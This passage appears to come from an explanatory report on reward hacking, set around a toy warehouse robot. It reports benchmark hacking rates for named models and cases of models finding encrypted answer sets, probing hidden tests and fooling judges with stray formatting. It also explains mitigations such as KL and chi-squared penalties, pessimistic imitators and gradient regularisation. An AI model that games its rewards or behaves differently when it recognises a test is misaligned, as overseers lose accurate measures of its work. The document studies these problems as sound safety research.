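The four experiments gave conflicting results. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. In Countdown-Code, the larger models were mostly more likely to learn to cheat from the contaminated collection, but Llama-3.1-8B resisted while some 3-billion-parameter models did not. All of the Countdown-Code models were small by current standards.

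Prasad and colleagues measured the highest hacking rate, 76.1%, in Claude Opus 4.6 and the lowest, 20.8%, in Kimi K2.5. The low figure is misleading because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

Roth and colleagues' results show little connection between a model's rate of shortcut use and the share of games it wins honestly. Across their twelve models, the correlation is about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player.

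Four models appear in both BAITBENCH and Hack-Verifiable Environments:

| Model | Hacking rate in BAITBENCH | Average rate in Hack-Verifiable Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest gaming rate of the four models in one experiment and nearly the lowest in the other. Gaming therefore depends heavily on the setup, so a single "hacking rate" for a model means little.

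Much of the disagreement probably arises because the experiments measure different things. SpecBench's gap consists largely of failures to build a working program, which models that program better avoid. BAITBENCH measures whether an agent takes an easy shortcut, and Countdown-Code measures how readily training teaches a model to take one. Difficulty also matters, since Roth and colleagues found that most models used shortcuts more often as games got harder, and SpecBench's gaps were larger on larger projects. A stronger model may therefore game less on a fixed set of tasks because it finds them easier, but game just as much on harder work. None of the four experiments tests that explanation directly. All four also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for which Luo and colleagues found far fewer violations than for the models just before them.

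### When the model recognises a test

All these methods rely on an agent behaving in a test as it would at work. A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, might behave better in tests than elsewhere. Suppose the robot takes a shortcut on 40% of ordinary shifts but recognises three-quarters of the tests and works honestly in those. The designers would see shortcuts in only 10% of tests. New task families wouldn't help if they also looked like tests.

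Some evidence suggests that models notice and investigate tests. Prasad and colleagues cite a March 2026 Anthropic post on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a model locating an encrypted answer set. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Both models used what they learned to gain an advantage, which is different from behaving well because somebody is watching.

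A model can learn to cheat under one set of instructions and look honest under another. Khalifa and colleagues showed this with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model to exploit the loophole. When they removed that instruction for testing, the cheating almost disappeared. The researchers wanted this difference in behaviour and supplied the instruction that served as the cue, so the result doesn't show that models find such cues by themselves.

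None of the four experiments compared tasks that looked like tests with otherwise identical tasks that looked like ordinary work, so they don't show how much recognising a test changed their results. The warehouse designers could make that comparison by running the same jobs with and without signs of a test, such as an unusual start time or an extra person with a clipboard, and comparing how often the robot takes shortcuts. A difference would show that the signs matter. If there were no difference, the robot might still be responding to some sign the designers hadn't noticed.

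They can also choose which shifts to score afterwards, using the scorer's recordings, so that nothing distinguishes the scored shifts while the robot is working. New kinds of orders are especially useful for this testing. If the warehouse starts taking upholstery work after training ends, the first few weeks of that work provide a held-out task family that nobody had to stage.

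## Penalising distance from a reference policy

Held-out tasks reveal gaming only after the robot has learned it. To make gaming less likely in the first place, designers can discourage the robot from moving far from a *reference policy*, an earlier or trusted policy whose behaviour they already know. The usual method subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. It became common when developers began training chatbots on human preferences, and it works if the reference rarely does harm and the proxy's errors are modest. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

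### The objective and its solution

Let π be the robot's policy, π₀ the reference policy and *R* the proxy reward. Training maximises:

E_π[*R*] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected proxy reward, and β sets how strongly distance from the reference policy is penalised. This section uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is measured in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. Written out in full, the objective is:

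Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*) − β Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)]

Because *R*(*a*) equals β ln exp(*R*(*a*)/β), the two sums combine:

−β Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*) / (π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β))]

The terms π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, turns them into a policy:

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

The objective now equals β ln *Z* − β D_KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π is π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

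Suppose the robot can close an area, help Ana or wait. The reference policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60, and their proxy rewards are 3, 1.5 and 1. With a β of 1, the three products are 0.01 × e³ = 0.201, 0.39 × e^1.5 = 1.748 and 0.60 × e = 1.631, which total 3.580. The robot closes the area with probability 0.201/3.580, or 5.6%. For the last column of the table, we assume that closing an area has a true reward of 0 and that the proxy rewards for the other two actions are correct.

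| β | Close | Help | Wait | KL (nats) | Expected proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0% | 39.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% | 0.01 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 0.08 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 48.1% | 27.2% | 0.68 | 1.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.15 |

A little training raises the true value slightly, because the robot helps more often. With a weaker penalty, the proxy keeps rising while the true value collapses. Closing becomes more likely than helping once β falls below 1.5/ln 39, or about 0.41.

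The penalty discourages closing the area, but would rule it out only if the reference policy gave it a probability of exactly zero, since zero times any finite number is zero.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the same rise and fall in language models. Three researchers at OpenAI wanted to track a true reward without paying people to judge every answer, so they replaced the people with a large *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

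They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) on the first curve and at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) on the second, and further optimisation lowers it. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula on values of *n* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models and more labels generally gave better gold scores.

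At a given distance from the reference policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty mostly made the run settle sooner, much as stopping it early would. The researchers warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain in proxy score. A distance that is safe with one training method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with another. The models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the fitted constants are only of historical interest. The researchers expected the curves to stop holding if a policy could deliberately manipulate its proxy.

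### Choosing β, or fixing a budget

The simplest way to choose β is to train with several values and compare the results on a measure not used in training, such as the tuning families. This requires a separate training run for each value.

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers double every reward and leave β at 1, they get the same policy as with the original rewards and a β of 0.5, and the robot closes the area 24.7% of the time instead of 5.6%.

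A fixed *KL budget* avoids this. Training maximises the proxy reward among policies whose divergence stays within a limit. The solution has the same form as before, with β set to the value that uses the whole budget. A budget of 0.68 nats gives the policy in the row for β = 0.5, and doubling the rewards does not change that policy.

The difference matters most when the robot discovers a much better exploit. Suppose the reward for closing an area is 10 instead of 3. With β fixed at 1, the robot closes it 98.5% of the time. With a budget of 0.08 nats, the robot can't close it more than about 7% of the time, however large the reward.

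Cohen, Bengio and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model for *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the model never learned anything. They switched to a design that keeps the total divergence within a budget, and they increased the budget gradually during training. A softer method, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) describe as common, adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

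A budget also has a drawback, because it gives the robot a reason to use all the distance it is allowed, even if exploits are the only way left to increase its reward. Under a fixed penalty rate, the robot departs from the reference only where the added reward outweighs the penalty.

### KL counts surprise, not damage

Suppose the robot can permanently close an area, an action the reference policy takes with probability 0.01. If the robot does this with certainty, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which is the most this decision can add. The area then stays closed, and the robot can go back to behaving exactly like the reference policy with no further divergence.

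Now suppose the robot raises its chance of offering Ana a tool from 39% to 49%. This adds about 0.02 nats of distance from the reference policy per decision. Over 500 decisions the total is 10 nats, more than twice the distance added by closing the area for good. A limit of 5 nats would allow the permanent closure but forbid the extra help.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also points out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while tiny, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

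KL is still better than some obvious alternatives, such as total variation, which Cohen and colleagues considered and Oberman uses to measure an advisor's influence. A total-variation penalty is the same whether the robot moves five percentage points from waiting to closing or from waiting to helping, so the robot shifts as much probability as it can to whatever the proxy rates highest. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total-variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. KL at least penalises an increase more when the action is rare. Raising closing from 1% to 6% incurs about eleven times the penalty of raising helping from 39% to 44%, if the other actions shrink in proportion.

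### Penalising the states visited

Small changes in action can also add up to a large change in the world. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that administers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, trained on a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

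They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each combination of state and action. They also replace KL with another divergence, called *chi-squared*:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

Here μ is the new policy's frequency for each combination and μ₀ is the reference's. Chi-squared penalises events that are rare under the reference much more severely than KL does. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference takes with probability 0.01, KL is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99. If the reference probability is 0.0001, KL only doubles to 9.2 nats, while χ² rises to 9,999.

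The penalty comes with a guarantee based on how well the proxy works under the reference policy. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the reference, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. The proof splits the standardised proxy into *r* times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − *r*² under the reference. A change of policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

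In the robot's single decision, *r* is 0.46. For the policy with a β of 1, the lower bound on the true gain is 0.011 standard deviations, and the actual gain is also about 0.011. For a β of 0.5, the bound is −0.92 and the actual change is −0.71. The designers can calculate the bound without knowing the new policy's true value, but they need *r*, which they could estimate by asking people to rate a sample of the reference robot's ordinary shifts.

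The bound also suggests weighting the √χ² penalty by the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²), which gives strong regularisation when the proxy is weak and none when it is perfect. No comparable rule exists for action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee the true reward in general.

They tested both kinds of penalty in simulations. In one simulation, self-driving cars had to ease congestion, with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. This is the same exploit as closing the corner where Ana does worst. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

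| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the worst hacking. The occupancy penalty also left room for real improvement, most clearly with insulin, where training on the true reward reached −43.4. But the table reports each method's results at the weight that scored best on the true reward, which real designers can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the occupancy penalty worked well over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice.

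Nobody can calculate the occupancy of a large system exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it from the output of a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that does something the reference policy never does. In some settings no policy can raise the bound above zero, even though a better policy exists, so the penalty prevents harm but doesn't allow improvement.

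For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. In that setting, χ² did slightly better than KL, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to stop being equivalent as language models took on long conversations and used tools. An agent that works through hundreds of steps is much more like the insulin example than like a chatbot giving a single answer.

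### Errors with heavy tails

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in expected reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The effect of optimising the proxy depends on how often *X* is extremely large.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *t* grows. Financial returns are a common example. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward and any positive divergence we choose, some policy has a higher expected proxy reward and a smaller divergence from the reference policy.

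The proof moves a probability of *c*/*t* onto outcomes that score above *t*, which raises the average score by about *c* or more. The divergence is roughly the probability moved times the logarithm of the factor by which those outcomes became more likely. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases.

Suppose *c* is 10 and the chance of a score above *t* is either 1/*t*³ or e^(−*t*).

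| Outcomes scoring above | Probability moved there | KL with the 1/*t*³ tail | KL with the e^(−*t*) tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Suppose a faulty tag reader very occasionally reports thousands of tools on Ana's bench. A robot could behave like the reference on 99 shifts out of 100 and trigger the fault on the other one. This would greatly raise its average score without helping Ana, and its divergence from the reference would stay tiny.

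Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference can't have a much higher true value than the reference, so almost all of the proxy gain is error.

Weakening the penalty does no harm if *X* and *V* are independent and both light-tailed, *V* has no upper limit, and the proxy varies continuously. Under these assumptions, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

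The doubtful assumption is independence. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the score is unbiased (the error averages zero at every level of true value), but errors occur only when the true value is mediocre. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre outcomes with large errors, and the expected true value falls back to average.

They also examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous result. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best input 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence from the reference policy by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible input, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

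Over-optimisation shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, yet the 2022 experiments found it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value depend on each other, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow large, which may allow real gains. They argue from a toy model that training is more likely to find such bad policies if developers cap the divergence, because a policy that can't move any further from the reference policy can still make its rare exploits more extreme.

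Designers can prevent this failure by limiting the reward, for example by counting no more than ten jobs per shift. This works for Ana's score, since she has only ten jobs, but it works less well for a trading system, because a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same capped reward.

Changing the divergence may help too. Kwa and colleagues note that applying KL to occupancy doesn't remove the weakness, but they leave open whether other penalties would. Chi-squared does remove it if the proxy's variance under the reference policy is finite, because the inequality in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof limits any shift in the proxy's average to its standard deviation under that policy times √χ². With the 1/*t*³ tail, χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row of the table to about 100 million in the last.

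### A reference that only imitates

Imitation can produce a reference policy like the one in the warehouse, which closes an area 1% of the time even though no sensible person would train it to do that. Suppose the designers recorded a trusted operator who never closed an area, then trained a model to predict her behaviour. Because the recordings don't cover every situation, the model still assigns a 1% probability to her closing an area.

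Keeping a robot close to this model doesn't keep it close to the operator, because training an imitator limits only the divergence from the operator to the model. A robot that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operator.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem is worst in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the operator's behaviour and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. The argument has four steps:

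1. Take any explanation of the operator's behaviour and pick a simple event that has never happened, such as the first upholstery order. Write a second explanation that is identical until the event and then switches to maximising the reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers the description of the event, the reward function, a search for a good policy and one number about the history. The imitator therefore gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
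3. Until the event happens, both explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When the event comes, the imitator still gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the switch. A trained agent can make the switch certain at a cost of at most Δ bits in total, however long it then keeps going.

If Δ were 20, the agent would incur a one-time penalty of about 14 nats and then pursue the reward freely. More recordings of the operator barely help. They will include some simple events that had never happened before, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extremely slowly.

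How much this matters depends on the size of Δ, which Cohen and colleagues don't estimate. The program has to include a search procedure and the rules of probability. If that took 1,000 bits, the upper bound on the distance would be about 690 nats, and the theorem wouldn't show that allowing a distance of 20 nats is unsafe. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and the argument depends on an agent being able to recognise the event and plan well enough to exploit it.

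Their experiment used much smaller budgets. Mixtral, a language model, played a student, and a trained version of it played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive, and untrained Mixtral was the reference policy. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned the teacher half the maximum reward every time. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

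The teacher used most of its budget at the start, establishing a pattern of silence. After a few empty turns, the reference policy also assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the teacher's distance from the reference. With a 10-nat budget, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained teacher better than the teacher with a 20-nat budget in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the one with a 10-nat budget in 84.7%.

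In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the divergence per word fell, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per word.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

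Their proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. Suppose three models remain:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
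| Wait | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.12 |

The robot now can't close the area without incurring an infinite penalty. If the set includes a correct model of the operator, which is very likely when the rule for dropping models is lenient enough, a penalty for departing from this imitator is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the operator herself. The requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might come close, though they hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic. A robot kept this close to its operator's behaviour may also never do the job much better than she does.

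### Penalising only the doubtful cases

Penalising every output also slows useful learning. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this when training image generators. They argue that only outputs with a misleading proxy reward need a penalty. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy, the formula for π\* makes the higher-scoring one more likely, which is a problem only if the score ranks them wrongly.

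GARDO looks for such cases by comparing scores within each batch. For each image, it finds the share of the other images that score lower on the proxy, then subtracts the average share that score lower on two other reward models. A large difference means the proxy ranks the image much higher than the other models do. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest difference.

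It also replaces the reference with the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 training steps. To encourage variety, it multiplies the training signal for above-average images by how much they differ from others made for the same prompt.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. The table shows results after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is a model that predicts human preferences and wasn't used in training.

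| Method | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept the full proxy gain and avoided most of the loss in predicted quality, but its HPSv3 score is still below the original model's and well below that of the model with a penalty on every image. The row without the variety step shows that the selective penalty and the new references account for only part of the benefit. On a second task, rendering text in images, GARDO scored 0.92 after 600 steps, and the model with a penalty on every image scored 0.86. Their HPSv3 scores were close, at 9.75 and 9.89.

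He and colleagues also report other quality measures, but two of them, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are not independent evidence because GARDO uses those models to decide which images to penalise. The method also depends on those models not sharing the proxy's mistakes, a weakness it has in common with held-out tests.

In the warehouse, the designers could apply the penalty on shifts where the share of available jobs looks much better than the number of jobs Ana can do in trials. Closing the corner raises the share but lowers the number Ana can do, so comparing the two would reveal it.

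Replacing the reference is riskier. Suppose the designers train the robot with a β of 1 and a penalty on every action, then make the resulting policy the new reference and train again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(*R*/β) once more, so *k* rounds give the same policy as one round with β divided by *k*. The robot closes the area 5.6% of the time after one round, 24.7% after two and 89.5% after four, though it stays close to its latest reference in each of the first few rounds. If the designers update the reference, they should keep the original and measure the total distance from it.

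## Penalising complexity and stopping early

A KL penalty is only as good as its reference policy. Designers who have no policy they trust can instead penalise the robot's policy for being complicated, or stop training before the proxy and the true objective come apart. Complexity penalties have a serious weakness, because the gaming policy is often simpler than the honest one. Early stopping needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy is. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

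### Three quantities called complexity

Researchers use the term "complexity penalty" for deductions that measure quite different things.

| What the penalty measures | Objective | Gaming it discourages | How designers can approximate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the policy's shortest description, *L*(π) | E[*R*] − λ*L*(π) | Exploits made of many special cases | Compress the policy, or count its rules |
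| Information that actions carry about the state, *I*(*S*; *A*) | E[*R*] − λ*I*(*S*; *A*) | Exploits that constantly track details | Compare the policy with a network that predicts its actions without seeing the state |
| Sharpness of the solution, ‖∇*J*‖² | E[*R*] − γ‖∇*J*‖² | Exploits that rely on narrow errors in the proxy | Measure the gradient at two nearby points |

*R* is the proxy reward, and λ and γ are weights the designers choose. *J* is the expected proxy reward as a function of the policy's parameters. Its gradient, ∇*J*, shows how steeply *J* changes as the parameters change.

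### When the exploit is shorter

A policy's description length is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can find that program in every case, so designers have to use an upper bound, such as the policy's compressed size. Penalties that shrink a neural network's parameters are a looser substitute.

The main objection to penalising length is that "close the area" is a very short rule. Suppose the robot can either do nothing, close the corner where Ana does worst, or learn to equip her for all ten jobs. The table gives each policy's length and two scores, the share of available jobs that Ana can do and the share of a fixed list of ten jobs that she can do.

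| Policy | Length (bits) | Share of available jobs | Share of fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Close the corner | 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Learn ten jobs | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the first score, closing the corner ties with learning ten jobs, so any length penalty favours closing the corner over learning the jobs. The robot closes the corner for every penalty up to 0.4/35, or about 11 points per 1,000 bits, and does nothing if the penalty is higher.

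On the fixed list, closing the corner is worse than doing nothing, so the exploit is gone even without the penalty. Adding the penalty can only do harm. If it is above 0.4/495 points per bit, or about 0.8 points per 1,000 bits, the robot stops learning the jobs and stands still.

In general, a length penalty prefers the honest policy *h* to the exploit *e* only if:

*R*ₕ − *R*ₑ > λ(*L*ₕ − *L*ₑ)

If the exploit is shorter and scores at least as high, no positive λ satisfies this.

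A short program can also produce complicated behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward with little more than a search procedure and an instruction to maximise the observed rewards. Such a program is much shorter than an account of what Ana needs. A robot running it might move tags on Monday and edit the log on Tuesday without the program getting any longer.

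Neural networks tend towards simple solutions even without a complexity penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) connects this tendency to *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on whatever easy feature happens to accompany the right answer. Its example is a vision model that learned to recognise insects by the leaves behind them and failed on other backgrounds. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin fit the same pattern, since "run right" is the shorter rule.

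### When a length penalty helps

The penalty helps when the exploit needs a separate trick for each task and the intended skill is general. Suppose the robot can memorise, for each order, a spot where the sensors count the tools but Ana can't reach them. Each spot takes 20 bits to describe, so 100 orders take 2,000 bits. This exploit scores 1.0, while a general skill at equipping benches scores 0.9 but takes only 500 bits.

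The honest policy beats the exploit if λ is above 0.1/1,500, or about 0.07 points per 1,000 bits. It beats doing nothing if λ is below 0.3/495, or about 0.6 points per 1,000 bits. Any λ between these values ranks the honest policy first. With only 20 orders, however, the exploit takes 400 bits, so it is both shorter and higher-scoring than the honest policy, and no complexity penalty can reverse their ranking.

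For this penalty to work, designers therefore need many varied tasks and a proxy that no single short rule can satisfy. The penalty could catch exploits like the lookup table that Codex wrote in place of a C compiler, because the table grows with every new test program, while a real compiler doesn't have to.

### Penalising information about the state

The information penalty measures how much the robot's action depends on what it sees. It has the same form as the average influence bonus:

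*I*(*S*; *A*) = sum over states of *p*(*s*) D_KL[ π(*a* | *s*) ‖ π̄(*a*) ]

Here π̄ is the robot's average behaviour across all states, so the penalty is a KL penalty with the policy's own average as the reference. To estimate it, designers can replace π̄ with a network that predicts the robot's actions without taking the state as input. Poor predictions can only make the estimate too high.

The penalty discourages the robot from waiting to see which of four equally likely routes Ben is heading for and then blocking it, because its action then carries 2 bits about the state on every trip. But a robot that blocks routes at random receives no penalty, because its choice carries no information about the state. The same random blocking earned the highest possible influence score earlier.

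The penalty also favours closing the corner. A robot that always closes it uses 0 bits, while one that sees which of ten equally likely jobs Ana has next and brings the right tools uses log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The penalty also barely discourages rare exploits. If the robot exploits a faulty tag reader on the one shift in 1,000 when the fault occurs, and otherwise behaves the same way every time, its actions carry only about 0.011 bits per shift. A description-length penalty would at least count the code that recognises the fault.

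### Penalising sharp solutions

A solution is *sharp* if a small change to the policy's parameters would greatly reduce the proxy reward, and *flat* if it would make little difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues that solutions that game the proxy are often sharp. For example, an AI judge may give a wrong answer a high score only if the answer has particular formatting.

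Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the squared gradient steers training towards flat solutions.
2. At a flat solution, small changes to the agent's actions also make little difference to the proxy reward.
3. If two similar actions have similar true rewards but very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about them.

They quantify the last step. A reward model predicts that people will prefer one answer to another with probability σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the difference in reward. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, so people prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. If the proxy rewards differ by more than 3, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer over 95% of the time. Each such pair adds at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)², or about 0.22, to the reward model's prediction loss. Avoiding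 such pairs keeps training to cases where the reward model is more accurate.

The proof assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions. Language models choose discrete words, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematical answer may be simply right or wrong.

Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary gradient on a batch of answers, moves the parameters a small step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the slope. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

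### Gradient regularisation against KL and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference data for the reward models and also judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
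|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation came first at every size, but it beat the next-best method by only 1.1 and 1.6 points on the two smaller models. Its 6.4-point lead at 3 billion parameters is more impressive, though the researchers tried only two KL weights at that size and repeated the full training process only at 1.5 billion parameters.

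The difference was larger when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Its accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Neither penalty was tuned for this task, so a better KL weight might have narrowed the gap. In an unpenalised run, the gradient also grew as the gaming began, which could warn designers during training.

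Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation in one of the three 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the one with the most accurate reward model. In the mathematics tasks with a rule-based check, gradient regularisation raised accuracy but slightly lowered the reward for correct formatting. This was arguably the intended effect, since the model trained without the penalty had concentrated on formatting at the expense of correct answers.

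The results for reference resets complicate the earlier warning about them. At the exact optimum, *k* resets give the same policy as dividing β by *k*. Yet in a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found no fixed β that matched resets. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the Pythia 1B model, but made almost no difference for Qwen 1.5B (82.0% against 82.5%). They attribute the advantage of resets to long training between them, which finds flatter solutions. The formula describes the exact optimum, but real training may take a different path and stop elsewhere.

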